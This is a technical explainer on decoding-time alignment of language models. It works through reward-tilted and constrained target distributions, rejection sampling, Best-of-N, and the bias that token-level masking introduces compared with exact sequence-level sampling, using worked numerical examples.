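# Token-level approximations of sequence-level targets in decoding-time alignment

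## Language models, steering at decoding time, and targets over whole responses

Decoding-time alignment changes what a language model writes without changing its weights, the numbers set by training. A separate procedure intervenes during generation by shifting the odds of the next word, discarding bad drafts, or choosing among several. People use it to make responses more helpful, hold them to a format, and keep them harmless. These goals are nearly always properties of the complete response, such as whether a proof is correct or whether an answer contains anything dangerous. But a language model generates text in small pieces and fixes each one before generating the next. Most practical methods therefore steer piece by piece, using an approximation of the whole-response goal, and this approximation introduces its own error.

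### Tokens, prefixes and the probability of a response

A language model generates text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabularies compared in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) range from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. At each step, the model takes the prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far, and assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The sampling program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and runs the model again. This process, called autoregressive generation, repeats until the program draws a special end token.

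The probability of a complete response is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · … · p(end | x, y)

If the model gives 0.5 to the first token, 0.2 to the second and 0.9 to stopping there, that two-token response has probability 0.09. Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* that many authors leave out the stopping probability, and that some sets of next-token probabilities assign part of the total probability to texts that never end. A cap on length rules out endless texts. From here on, the prompt x is fixed and p(y) means p(y | x).

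### Saying what to sample from

One can retrain the unmodified model, called the base model, toward a goal, which requires a training run but adds no computation to sampling afterwards. One can instead freeze the base model and alter the sampling, which takes extra computation on every response but lets the goal change from one request to the next. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that both methods aim at a target distribution over complete responses. On their view, alignment has two separate parts, choosing the target and sampling from it, and either can fail while the other succeeds.

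Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, write the target in a form general enough for everything that follows:

π(y) = p(y) · τ(y) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) · τ(y), summed over all responses

Here τ is the tilt, a non-negative score for a complete response. If two responses are equally likely under the base model but one has twice the tilt, that one is twice as likely under the target. Z is the normalising constant, which makes the probabilities add up to one. It equals the average tilt of responses sampled from the base model.

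### Two measures of distance

A method that only approximates π needs some measure of how far off it is. One is the KL divergence, the average log ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken under the first of them:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / p(y) )

The other is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one event.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, one good and one bad. The base model p gives each probability 0.5, and a steered sampler q gives the good one 0.75. The total variation distance between p and q is 0.25. With natural logarithms, KL(q‖p) is about 0.131 and KL(p‖q) is about 0.144, so the order of the arguments matters. If q instead never produces the bad response, total variation rises to 0.5 and KL(q‖p) to log 2, about 0.693, but KL(p‖q) is infinite because p gives the bad response positive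 probability and q gives it zero.

If a sampler is within 0.01, in total variation distance, of a target that never produces harmful text, it produces harmful text at most 1% of the time.

### Reward with a penalty for drifting

The most common target starts from a reward r(y), a numerical score for the response that usually comes from a second trained network, the reward model. Simply maximising the average reward does badly. As Korbak and colleagues explain, the optimum is a model that writes its single highest-scoring response every time, and this would be so even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The usual remedy is to charge for distance from the base model and look for the distribution q that maximises

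E_q[r(y)] − β · KL(q‖p)

where E_q is the average under q and β > 0 sets the price. The solution is the target with tilt exp(r(y)/β):

π(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) needs only a little algebra. Write r(y) as β · log exp(r(y)/β), so that the reward and the penalty merge into a single logarithm, then multiply and divide by Z inside it:

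E_q[r(y)] − β · KL(q‖p) = −β · Σ q(y) · log( q(y) / (p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ) = −β · KL(q‖π) + β · log Z

The term β · log Z does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals π, so π is the unique best choice. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the same result from a more general identity and notes that control theorists knew it by 2007 and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

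By the same algebra, a sampler q that doesn't match the target π scores exactly β · KL(q‖π) below the maximum of the penalised objective. Sampling accurately from this target is therefore the same problem as scoring well on that objective.

β has a strong effect. With two equally likely responses whose rewards are 1 and 0, β = 1 gives the better one a probability of 73%, and β = 0.1 gives it 99.995%. A very large β brings back the base model.

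### Constraints, products and powers

A hard constraint replaces the reward with a yes-or-no test b(y), equal to 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails:

π(y) = p(y) · b(y) / Z

Z is now the probability that the base model's response passes the test. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) show in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* that, of all distributions that never break the rule, this target has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, which makes it the natural choice when a rule admits no exceptions. It gives forbidden responses zero probability and preserves the relative odds of the permitted ones. If the constraint limits average harm instead of banning every harmful response, the target is again an exponential tilt.

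Several models can also define a target together. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, study, among other combinations, the weighted product, which for two models with weights a and b is

π(y) = p₁(y)ᵃ · p₂(y)ᵇ / Z

With both weights equal to one and p₁ as the base model, the tilt is p₂(y). The two models can be one network with two different prompts. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2 the openings "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" and looked for endings that suit both. James Baldwin is likely after the author prompt but unlikely after the physicist prompt, so the product gives him little weight, while Carl Sagan gets a high weight. If either model gives a response zero probability, the product is also zero.

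The last form needs no outside score at all. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raise the base model's own probability to a power α greater than one:

π(y) = p(y)^α / Z

The tilt is p(y)^(α−1). At α = 2, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. Karan and Du propose this target for reasoning problems, on the idea that the base model already assigns higher probability to good complete solutions and its distribution needs only sharpening. Reward tilts, powers and products can be combined freely, and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) treats them as cases of one formula with adjustable exponents.

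### Why nobody can sum the normalising constant

For any single response, p(y) · τ(y) is easy to compute. We run the model over the response, multiply the token probabilities together, and multiply the result by the tilt τ(y). But Z is a sum over every possible response. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, so there are 201,088^100, or about 10^530, token sequences of length 100, which is roughly one paragraph. A machine that had scored 10^18 responses every second since the Big Bang would have scored fewer than 10^36 of them.

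Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too many to sum over. With only three plausible tokens at each step, there are still about 5 × 10^47 paragraphs. Since Z is an average under the base model, one can estimate it by sampling responses and averaging their tilts, but the estimate is unreliable in the cases that matter most. If the tilt is zero for 999 responses in 1,000, a batch of 100 gives an estimate of exactly zero about nine times in ten.

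An algorithm can sometimes find the target's next-token probabilities without computing the sum, but no efficient algorithm can do so in general unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Kim and colleagues proved this for hard constraints. In their proof, a base model writes out a difficult puzzle followed by a proposed answer, and a constraint checks the answer. A fast model that sampled exactly from the resulting target, token by token, would let us determine which puzzles have answers.

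### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling avoids computing Z by working on complete responses. It draws a response y from the base model, computes its tilt τ(y), and keeps it with probability τ(y)/τmax, where τmax is the largest tilt that any response can have. Otherwise, it discards the response and draws again. The probability of drawing and keeping y on any one attempt is p(y) · τ(y)/τmax, which is proportional to the target, so the kept responses follow the target distribution exactly. With a hard constraint, the procedure is simply to sample until a response satisfies the constraint.

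The method takes τmax/Z drafts on average, which equals the largest ratio π(y)/p(y) over all responses. Rohatgi and colleagues use this ratio to measure the method's running time.

Suppose that 1 response in 1,000 is acceptable. Then Z is 0.001, each acceptable response is 1,000 times as likely under the target as under the base model, and it takes 1,000 drafts on average to get an acceptable one. If responses are 100 tokens long, that means generating an average of 100,000 tokens for each acceptable response. The first 1,000 drafts all fail 37% of the time, and about 1% of runs need more than 4,600 drafts. The total variation distance between the target and the base model is 0.999, and the KL divergence of the target from the base model is log 1,000, or about 6.9.

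Kim and colleagues sampled 30-token texts from Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and kept only those containing the word "amazing". The acceptance rate was 0.0023, or about one in 435. They raised it to 0.416 by training a second model to imitate the target and filtering that model's output instead, but the resulting method is not exact and loses the advantage of needing no training.

### Best-of-N

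Best-of-N limits computation by generating only N complete responses and returning the one with the highest score. If each response has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being acceptable and N = 1,000, the procedure has a 37% chance of generating no acceptable response and therefore returning an unacceptable one. Raising N to 5,000 cuts that chance to 0.7%.

Even without such failures, Best-of-N generally does not sample from the reward-tilted target. If three equally likely responses have rewards 0, 1 and 2, Best-of-2 returns them with probabilities 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. The middle response is then three times as likely as the worst, but the best is only 1.67 times as likely as the middle one. The tilt exp(r/β) would make those two ratios equal for any β. They differ here because Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the rewards, while the tilt depends on their size. Soft Best-of-N fixes this by picking one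 of the N candidates at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). Wang and colleagues cite a proof that its KL error shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

Many papers give the KL divergence of Best-of-N from the base model as log N − (N−1)/N. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound. In the earlier example with two responses, Best-of-2 returns the good response with probability 0.75, and its true divergence is 0.131, while the formula gives 0.193. As N grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds 0.693.

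Best-of-N can miss the target and still produce good responses, and the target itself is suspect when the reward model is wrong. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first rose with N and then fell, as the procedure chose responses that the reward model overrated. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) nevertheless proved that Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal when measured by how often its response beats one from the base model.

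Both procedures must generate a complete response before they can evaluate any of it. The number of drafts needed can grow exponentially with length. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the ratio of target to base probability can double with every token, even if no single next-token probability more than doubles. Over 100 tokens, that comes to about 10^30 drafts. A single pass would be enough if we knew the target's own next-token probabilities, but those depend on the future value of each prefix, which is the average tilt of the complete responses that the base model would generate from it.

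## The exact next-token rule and the error made by replacing it

### Summing the target over continuations

Let V(s) be the future value of a prefix s. V equals Z at the empty prefix and the tilt τ(y) at a complete response y.

To get the target's next-token probabilities, start with the probability that a response sampled from the target begins with s. This is the sum of π(y) over every response y that begins with s. All of these responses share the factor p(s), the probability that the base model's response begins with s, so it comes out of the sum:

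π(s) = Σ p(y) · τ(y) / Z = p(s) · [ Σ p(rest | s) · τ(s, rest) ] / Z = p(s) · V(s) / Z

The bracket is the average tilt of the base model's completions of s, which is V(s) by definition. Now add one more token, a. Dividing π(s, a) by π(s) gives

π(a | s) = p(a | s) · V(s, a) / V(s)

and Z has cancelled. V(s) is the same for all candidate tokens, so the exact rule multiplies each token's base probability by the future value of the prefix it would create, then rescales. Even V(s) needs no separate computation, because it equals the sum of p(a | s) · V(s, a) over the vocabulary.

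Rohatgi and colleagues prove the rule this way for any tilt. With a hard constraint, V(s) is the probability that the base model's completion of s passes the test, and the rule reduces to Bayes' theorem. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), which studies how to make a model's output follow a grammar, derives the rule in that form and identifies it as a Doob h-transform, a standard construction in probability theory for conditioning a random process on how it ends. *Attention Meets Reachability* calls V the "survival probability", Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) call it future validity in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, and *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) calls it a "context-specific global normalisation constant".

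The rest of the derivation uses a small example in which the first token of a response is either A or B. The base model picks A with probability 0.9, and 20% of the responses starting with A are harmless. It picks B with probability 0.1, and 90% of the responses starting with B are harmless. The target is the base model's distribution restricted to harmless responses, so V(A) = 0.2 and V(B) = 0.9. Multiplying these values by the base probabilities gives 0.18 and 0.09, which add up to Z = 0.27. The probability that a response from the target starts with A is therefore 0.18/0.27, or 2/3.

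A rule that blocks harm only when it appears leaves the first step unchanged, because neither A nor B is harmful in itself, so A keeps its probability of 0.9. At later steps, the rule removes harmful tokens and rescales the probabilities of the remaining ones. Every response it produces is harmless, as under the target, but 90% begin with A instead of 67%.

### Why the future value is as hard as the original problem

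Following the exact rule is no easier than computing Z. The rule uses V(s), which is the normalising constant Z of the problem in which s is the prompt. Conversely, knowing the target's exact next-token probabilities would let us compute Z. We could pick any response y with a positive tilt, multiply those probabilities along it to get π(y), and solve π(y) = p(y) · τ(y) / Z for Z, which is the sum over all responses.

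Even very simple constraints can make the probability of meeting them hard to compute. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) proved that computing it is #P-hard when a response must have an exact length. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The proof takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a base model that first writes m random bits, one per variable. The model ends its response there if the bits make the formula true, and otherwise writes one extra token before ending. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, since checking a single assignment is easy. But the probability that the response ends right after the m bits is the number of assignments that satisfy the formula, divided by 2^m, so computing the future value exactly would give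 the number of solutions.

The base model in the proof is contrived, and the theorem concerns the worst case. Pachet and Roy also describe cases that stay easy. A fixed opening is easy to enforce, because one can put it in the prompt and sample as usual. If the next-token probabilities depended only on a bounded summary of the past, such as the last two words, dynamic programming could compute V for any constraint that a finite-state machine can check. But a modern language model's probabilities can depend on the entire prefix, so in general no such summary exists. A simpler base model doesn't always make V easy to compute either. Nie and colleagues prove that for context-free grammars, the nested rules that describe most programming languages, computing V is #P-hard even when the base model draws every token independently.

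One can estimate V(s, a) the same way as Z, by sampling completions and averaging their tilts. In the example, 100 completions after each token would give V(A) and V(B) with standard errors of 0.04 and 0.03, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But a real model has a whole vocabulary of candidates at every step, and when the future value is tiny, the estimate is as unreliable as it is for Z. When Nie and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, for strings of balanced brackets, its unconstrained output had about a one in ten million chance of being valid.

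Rohatgi and colleagues prove a lower bound for algorithms that can call the base model and score complete responses but have no future values. To be accurate on every problem of a given difficulty, such an algorithm needs a number of score evaluations at least proportional to the largest ratio of target to base probability. The same ratio determines how many samples rejection sampling needs. Practical methods therefore leave V out, as blocking does, or replace it with an estimate, such as a reward model's score for the unfinished response.

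### Local normalisers and the size of the bias

A token-level rule multiplies each base probability by some factor u(s, a) that it can compute on the spot. It then divides by the local normaliser,

L(s) = Σ p(a | s) · u(s, a), summed over all tokens a

so that the next-token probabilities add up to one. For the blocking rule, u is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a forbidden one, and L is the share of the base model's probability that falls on permitted tokens.

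Suppose that the factors along any complete response multiply to its tilt. With blocking they do, since the product is 1 if no token broke the rule and 0 otherwise. Write L₁, L₂ and so on for the local normalisers that the rule meets on its way to a response y of n tokens, and W(y) for their product. The distribution q that the rule samples from is then

q(y) = p(y) · τ(y) / W(y), where W(y) = L₁ · L₂ · … · Lₙ

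The target has the same numerator over a different denominator, π(y) = p(y) · τ(y) / Z. Dividing one by the other leaves

q(y) / π(y) = Z / W(y)

and taking logarithms and averaging under q gives

KL(q‖π) = log Z − E_q[ log L₁ + log L₂ + … + log Lₙ ]

We can check this on the example by assuming that any harm occurs in the second token. The rule removes nothing at the first step, so L₁ = 1. At the second step it removes 80% of the base probability after A and 10% after B, so L₂ is 0.2 after A and 0.9 after B.

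| First token | Base probability | W | Sampled (q) | Target (π) | q/π = 0.27/W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.900 | 0.667 | 1.35 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.333 | 0.30 |

With natural logarithms, log Z is −1.309, and the expected sum of the log normalisers is 0.9 · log 0.2 + 0.1 · log 0.9, or −1.459. The difference is a KL divergence of 0.150 nats, which matches the value computed directly from the sampled and target columns. The total variation distance is 0.9 − 0.667 = 0.233, so out of 1,000 responses, about 233 that should begin with B begin with A.

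The last column shows the source of the error. After A, the token-level rule removes four fifths of the probability and multiplies the rest by five so that it sums to one. After B, it removes a tenth and multiplies the rest by 1.11. Under the target, the larger loss after A makes A less likely as the first token. The token-level rule chooses the first token before this loss occurs, and rescaling then removes the loss's effect. The rule therefore produces responses with small accumulated normalisers too often.

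A further identity makes the source of the bias plainer. Since q(y) · W(y) = p(y) · τ(y), and the right-hand side adds up to Z over all responses, the average of W under q is exactly Z. (This assumes that the rule never reaches a prefix from which every next token is forbidden.) Substituting it into the formula for the divergence gives

KL(q‖π) = log E_q[W] − E_q[log W]

The log of an average is never less than the average of the logs, and the two are equal only when the quantity does not vary. The bias therefore depends on how much W varies between responses, not on its overall scale. If every W were a thousand times smaller, both terms would fall by log 1,000 and the divergence would stay the same. Sequential Monte Carlo uses the product W as a weight to correct the sample.

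### When the normalisers are equal

If 20% of the completions are instead harmless after either first token, then Z = 0.2 and W = 0.2 for every harmless response. The blocking rule produces A first 90% of the time, and the target also gives A a probability of 0.18/0.20 = 0.9. The rule has no bias, even though it discards 80% of the base model's probability.

Longer responses don't change this. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a base model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a target that forbids c. The local normaliser is 2/3 at every step, whatever letters came before. For a response of 100 letters, Z is (2/3)^100, or about 2.5 × 10^−18, so rejection sampling would need about 4 × 10^17 drafts to get one acceptable response. Blocking c at each step samples exactly from the target in a single pass.

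The product of the normalisers must match across responses, but the individual normalisers can differ. If one response loses half its probability at the first step and another loses half at the last, their relative odds are still correct.

Blocking can distort the target even under a constraint that looks almost as simple. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) works through a base model that writes three random bits, exactly one of which must be a 1. The target gives probability 1/3 to each permitted string, 001, 010 and 100. Blocking gives 1/4 to each of 001 and 010, and 1/2 to 100. After an opening 1, the rule has to force both remaining bits, so the product of the normalisers, W, is 1/4. The strings that open with 0 need only one forced bit, so W = 1/2. With Z = 3/8, the ratio Z/W is 3/2 for 100 and 3/4 for the other two strings, which are the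 factors by which blocking changes their target probabilities.

*Attention Meets Reachability* and Nie and colleagues both prove that, for a single step, blocking gives the exact next-token probabilities if and only if all permitted tokens have the same future value. When the values differ, *Attention Meets Reachability* bounds the one-step KL divergence by the log of the ratio between the highest and lowest future values. In the two-token example, that ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and its log is 1.50, ten times the actual divergence.

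The bound is loose because it ignores how the base model divides its probability between the tokens. If the harmless shares stay at 20% and 90% and only the base probability of A varies, the total variation distance peaks at 0.36, when A has a probability of 0.68, and shrinks to 0.03 when A has 0.99. A token that the base model rarely writes can have a much higher future value than the other tokens without changing the overall distribution much. A large spread in future values is therefore necessary for a large bias, but not sufficient.

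Differences can also build up over a response. Suppose a response contains ten independent choices like the one between A and B, each followed by its own risk of harm. The KL divergence adds up to 1.50 nats across the choices, and the total variation distance rises from 0.233 to 0.632. In this case, every choice spreads out the values of W in the same way, and nothing later in the response narrows the spread.

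Nie and colleagues measured the bias on sets of strings small enough to list in full, which makes the exact target computable. For Qwen3-8B and balanced-bracket strings of length 16 with at most three levels of nesting, the total variation distance between the distribution produced by blocking and the target was 0.996, close to the maximum of 1. For sets of 3 to 24 valid JSON strings, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. When they used the exact future values instead, the JSON gap vanished to within numerical precision, as expected under the exact rule.

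A substitute that takes little compute looks one token ahead and adds up the probability of the tokens that would then be permitted. In a separate bracket test, this lowered the distance from 0.418 to 0.359, while exact future values lowered it to 0.014. On some JSON formats, the one-token lookahead made the bias worse. These tests used tiny formal languages, and the figures shouldn't be applied to ordinary prose, where the permitted tokens may have much more similar futures.

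### Local and global normalisation

Researchers who built models for labelling and parsing sentences encountered the same two denominators before anyone used them to steer large language models. A locally normalised model converts scores into probabilities at every step. A globally normalised model adds up the raw scores of a whole sequence and rescales once, over all possible sequences. If both models use the same scores, the first divides the product of exponentiated scores by W and the second divides it by Z, so the ratio of the first probability to the second is again Z/W.

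Andor, Alberti and colleagues (2016) proved in *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* that global models can represent strictly more than local ones, a theorem they credit to Smith and Johnson (2007). The proof assumes that the score at each step can depend only on the part of the input read so far. For example, two sentences might share their first two words and differ in the third, which determines the correct label for the second. A local model must divide its probability between the two labels at the second word, before it reads the third, and no later step can revise the division. Because of this limitation, called label bias, its probabilities for the correct labellings of the two sentences add up to at most 1. A global model can bring both close to 1, because a mismatch at the third word lowers the score of the whole sequence relative to its rivals.

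Letting the model look a fixed number of words ahead doesn't solve the problem because, as Andor and colleagues point out, repeating the ambiguous word enough times defeats any fixed lookahead. But a local model can represent any distribution over labels if its scores depend on the entire input.

A language model answering a prompt has the whole prompt from the start. Goyal, Dyer and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Global and Local Normalization*, note that local and global models are equally expressive in principle under this condition. This equivalence concerns the best available scores, and doesn't mean that one can keep a local model's scores and leave out the normalisers. When Goyal and colleagues did this with a translation system, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 27.62 to 4.30.

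They also trained a version of the system with self-normalisation, which penalises the squared log of each local normaliser. The average log normaliser in training fell from 24.7 to 0.65, while BLEU fell only to 26.63. If every local normaliser were exactly 1, W would be 1 for all sequences and the two kinds of model would coincide. Even so, Goyal and colleagues found that global normalisation worked better when they trained models together with beam search, an approximate search that keeps only a few candidates at each step. They attribute this to the requirement that a local model's scores for the continuations of a bad candidate sum to one, which means those continuations can still take places among the candidates kept.

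The gap also appears with modern language models. In the GPT-2 experiment with the physicist and author prompts, Chan and colleagues generated 200 completions and scored each one both by multiplying the two prompts' probabilities for the whole string and by multiplying and rescaling at every token. As a reference, they used the model's probabilities after the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation with the reference was 0.958 for the whole-string scores and 0.090 for the token-level scores, the latter statistically indistinguishable from zero. The token-level version gave too much weight to "a great guy", whose first word is plausible after either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". All 200 completions came from a search guided by the token-level scores, so the comparison covers only strings that this search could find.

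A model that chooses one token at a time can still sample exactly from any target of the form p(y) · τ(y)/Z, with Z positive and finite, if it may use the true future value. Cotterell and colleagues prove that every language model, meaning any probability distribution over finite strings, has a locally normalised form. In this form, the probability of the next token is the probability that a string begins with the prefix plus that token, divided by the probability that it begins with the prefix alone. Applied to the target π, this gives the exact rule, which multiplies the probability of token a under p by u(s, a) = V(s, a)/V(s). The local normaliser L(s) is then 1 at every prefix. In the example, the factors are 0.2/0.27 = 0.741 for A and 0.9/0.27 = 3.33 for B, and 0.9 · 0.741 + 0.1 · 3.33 = 1.

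*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an autoregressive model as sampling step by step from a global model, with learned next-token probabilities replacing the exact ones, which are intractable to compute. Learning cannot always make this replacement accurate. In *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) constructed distributions in which scoring a complete string is fast but the next-token probabilities are NP-hard even to approximate. They showed that a model that computes each next-token probability quickly cannot fit such a distribution at all lengths unless its number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length. The proof relies on the widely held assumption that NP-complete problems have no fast solution even with a modest amount of precomputed help for each input length.

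Such models can also fail to represent the constraint itself. Lin and colleagues show that for some rules, a fast program can check any finished string, but no such model gives positive probability to exactly the strings that pass.

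## Masking tokens, multiplying models and sharpening probabilities

Three common decoding rules need no reward model. Masking removes tokens that would break a required format, product rules multiply the next-token probabilities of several models, and a low sampling temperature sharpens the probabilities of a single model. All three rescale the probabilities at every token, so each makes a response too likely or too unlikely by the ratio Z/W from the last section. They differ in what they leave out about later tokens and in how much this matters.

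### Masking

Software usually implements the blocking rule by masking. A program called a constrainer follows the response as the model writes it and blocks every token that cannot lead to a valid response. Developers use masking to get well-formed JSON, database queries and calls to other software, where one missing bracket can make the output useless. As before, the target is the base model's distribution restricted to valid responses. The mask shows whether each token's future value is positive, but not how large it is.

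*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with five-bit responses. Its grammar accepts 00000 and all sixteen strings that begin with 1. The base model gives 0 and 1 equal probability at every step, so all 32 strings are equally likely, and the target gives each of the 17 valid ones a probability of 1/17. Masking changes nothing at the first step, because either bit can begin a valid string. Half of the masked model's responses therefore begin with 0, and the mask then forces four more zeros. The string 00000 gets a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17, and the other sixteen strings share the remaining half. The total variation distance from the target is 0.441, and the KL divergence KL(q‖π) is 0.754 nats.

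The future value is 1/16 after an opening 0 and 1 after an opening 1. Weighting the two bits by these values would give the correct odds of 1 to 16.

If the tokens permitted at a step have total probability L under the base model, the masked next-token distribution has a KL divergence of log(1/L) from the base model's. This is 0.69 nats when the permitted tokens have half the probability and 4.6 nats when they have 1%. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, add up these divergences over a response and call the average total a "projection tax". It equals KL(q‖p), where q is the masked distribution over whole responses and p is the base model's.

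This tax is not the bias, because the target differs from the base model too. Its divergence from the base model is log(1/Z), the minimum for any distribution over valid responses, so only the excess over log(1/Z) is bias. In the five-bit example, we can split both totals by step:

| | First bit | Later bits | Total divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
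| Target | 0.469 | 0.163 | 0.633 |

The totals differ by the 0.754 nats of bias, up to rounding. Masking makes the smallest possible change at each step, given the prefix it has reached, whereas the target makes a large change at the first bit and so avoids most of the forced zeros later. The tax can also be high without any bias. In the earlier example of 100 letters with c forbidden, the tax is about 40.5 nats, and the target has exactly the same divergence from the base model.

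### Learned factors and backtracking

Özgü and colleagues measured the bias of masking on 14 small grammars for formulas about fixed-length binary numbers, using Mistral-7B-Instruct as the base model. They computed the divergence in the other direction, KL(π‖q), which is 0.469 nats in the five-bit example. On the 14 grammars it ranged from 0.006 to 0.522, with a mean of 0.165. These figures may understate the bias because they cover only the valid strings found among 1,000 samples from the base model, with both distributions rescaled to that set. A string that masking produces far too often may be so rare under the base model that it never appears in those samples.

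Their correction, SHIM, is a small model that estimates the future value of each permitted token. It needs little computation because it reuses information the constrainer already has: the current position in the grammar and the words that a partial word could still become. For each grammar, Özgü and colleagues sampled 1,000 responses without a mask, labelled every token by whether the finished response was valid, and fitted a regression to those labels. During generation, the sampler multiplies each permitted token's probability by the estimate and rescales.

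With logistic regression, the mean divergence fell from 0.165 to 0.038, and generation was no slower than with masking alone. The estimate is still approximate, because the base model can continue two prefixes very differently even when they share a grammatical state. Results on four database queries were mixed, and the correction raised the divergence from 0.251 to 0.375 for the only query that joined tables.

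A sampler can also undo tokens that turn out to be mistakes. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and Li, 2025) gives an example in which a code model must name the PyTorch function that computes the rank of a matrix. The model's most likely choice, `matrix_rank`, has a probability of 57.44%, but the installed version of PyTorch no longer includes it. The correct name, `linalg.matrix_rank`, has 19.21%, and `matrix_power`, which does something else, has 0.20%. Removing the invalid name should leave the correct one 96 times as likely as `matrix_power`. Masking instead gives `matrix_power` a probability of 57.70% and the correct name 20.12%.

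The mask permits the token "matrix" because some valid names begin with it. After "matrix" and an underscore, the model assigns 99.59% of its next-token probability to "rank", which the mask forbids. Rescaling then moves nearly all of that probability to "power".

When AdapTrack finds a dead end, it recomputes how likely the earlier tokens should have been. Here the probability of opening with "matrix" drops from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the algorithm keeps that token about 0.9% of the time and otherwise draws a different one. It treats every unexplored continuation as valid, so it can correct only for dead ends it has found.

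Li and colleagues also tested AdapTrack on 419 functions from TensorFlow, another programming library, which they chose to provoke the problem. The functions' old names work in the newer version only with a longer prefix. Using greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, DeepSeek Coder 6.7B produced the right name for the newer version 10.98% of the time under masking and 50.60% with AdapTrack. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, also with greedy decoding, the same model improved from 31.10% to 41.90%. Across the models tested, AdapTrack needed about 60% more model calls than masking in the newer-version setting.

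*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) compares three methods that differ in how far back a sampler goes after an error. Masking goes back one token. An earlier method, ASAp, removes the failed string's probability and restarts the response. The paper's own method goes back a random distance, usually to a recent token where the model was uncertain.

They first tested these methods on a simulated model that writes three letters, each A, B or C with equal probability, and forbade every string beginning with A except AAC. As in the five-bit example, one first letter leads to a single valid string and the others lead to many. The KL divergence from the target was 0.384 nats for masking, 0.154 for partial backtracking and 0.001 for ASAp, which is no more than sampling noise.

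ASAp was accurate but impractical for longer text. When Melcer and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct for short pieces that avoid a given vowel, ASAp needed an average of 321 model evaluations per token of output and often hit the computing limit after a few words. Partial backtracking needed 4.2 evaluations per token and masking needed only one, but masking often satisfied the rule by misspelling words. In instructions for tying a tie without the letter I, it produced measurements in "unches". Raters who didn't know which method had produced each text gave masking 3.56 out of 5 for quality, partial backtracking 4.52, and unconstrained text, which broke the rule every time, 4.68. These averages are rough because there were only 25 texts per method. The misspellings have the same cause as `matrix_power`, since the mask intervenes only after the model has generated the start of a word it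 cannot finish.

### Accuracy lost to the format or the constrainer

Masking often lowers accuracy, but bias isn't always the reason. Reddy and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model answered 76.0% of MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, correctly with a plain prompt, 70.8% when the prompt described a JSON format, and 47.6% when a mask enforced the format. They blame the rescaling of low-probability tokens. To fix this, they have the model write a draft without the mask, then put the draft in the prompt and generate the formatted answer under the mask. On the GSM8K school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model from 15.24% to 39.04%.

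The gain is real, but it is weak evidence that masking had sampled from the wrong distribution. In the worked example, a valid response is a fixed opening, then an answer, then a fixed ending. The mask forces the same opening on every response, so however improbable that opening is, it multiplies W by the same amount for every answer and leaves the answers' relative odds unchanged. Sampling exactly from the target would therefore give nearly the same answers as masking. The target itself is more likely the problem, because the format leaves no room for reasoning before the answer. The draft provides that room and, by changing the prompt, also changes the target.

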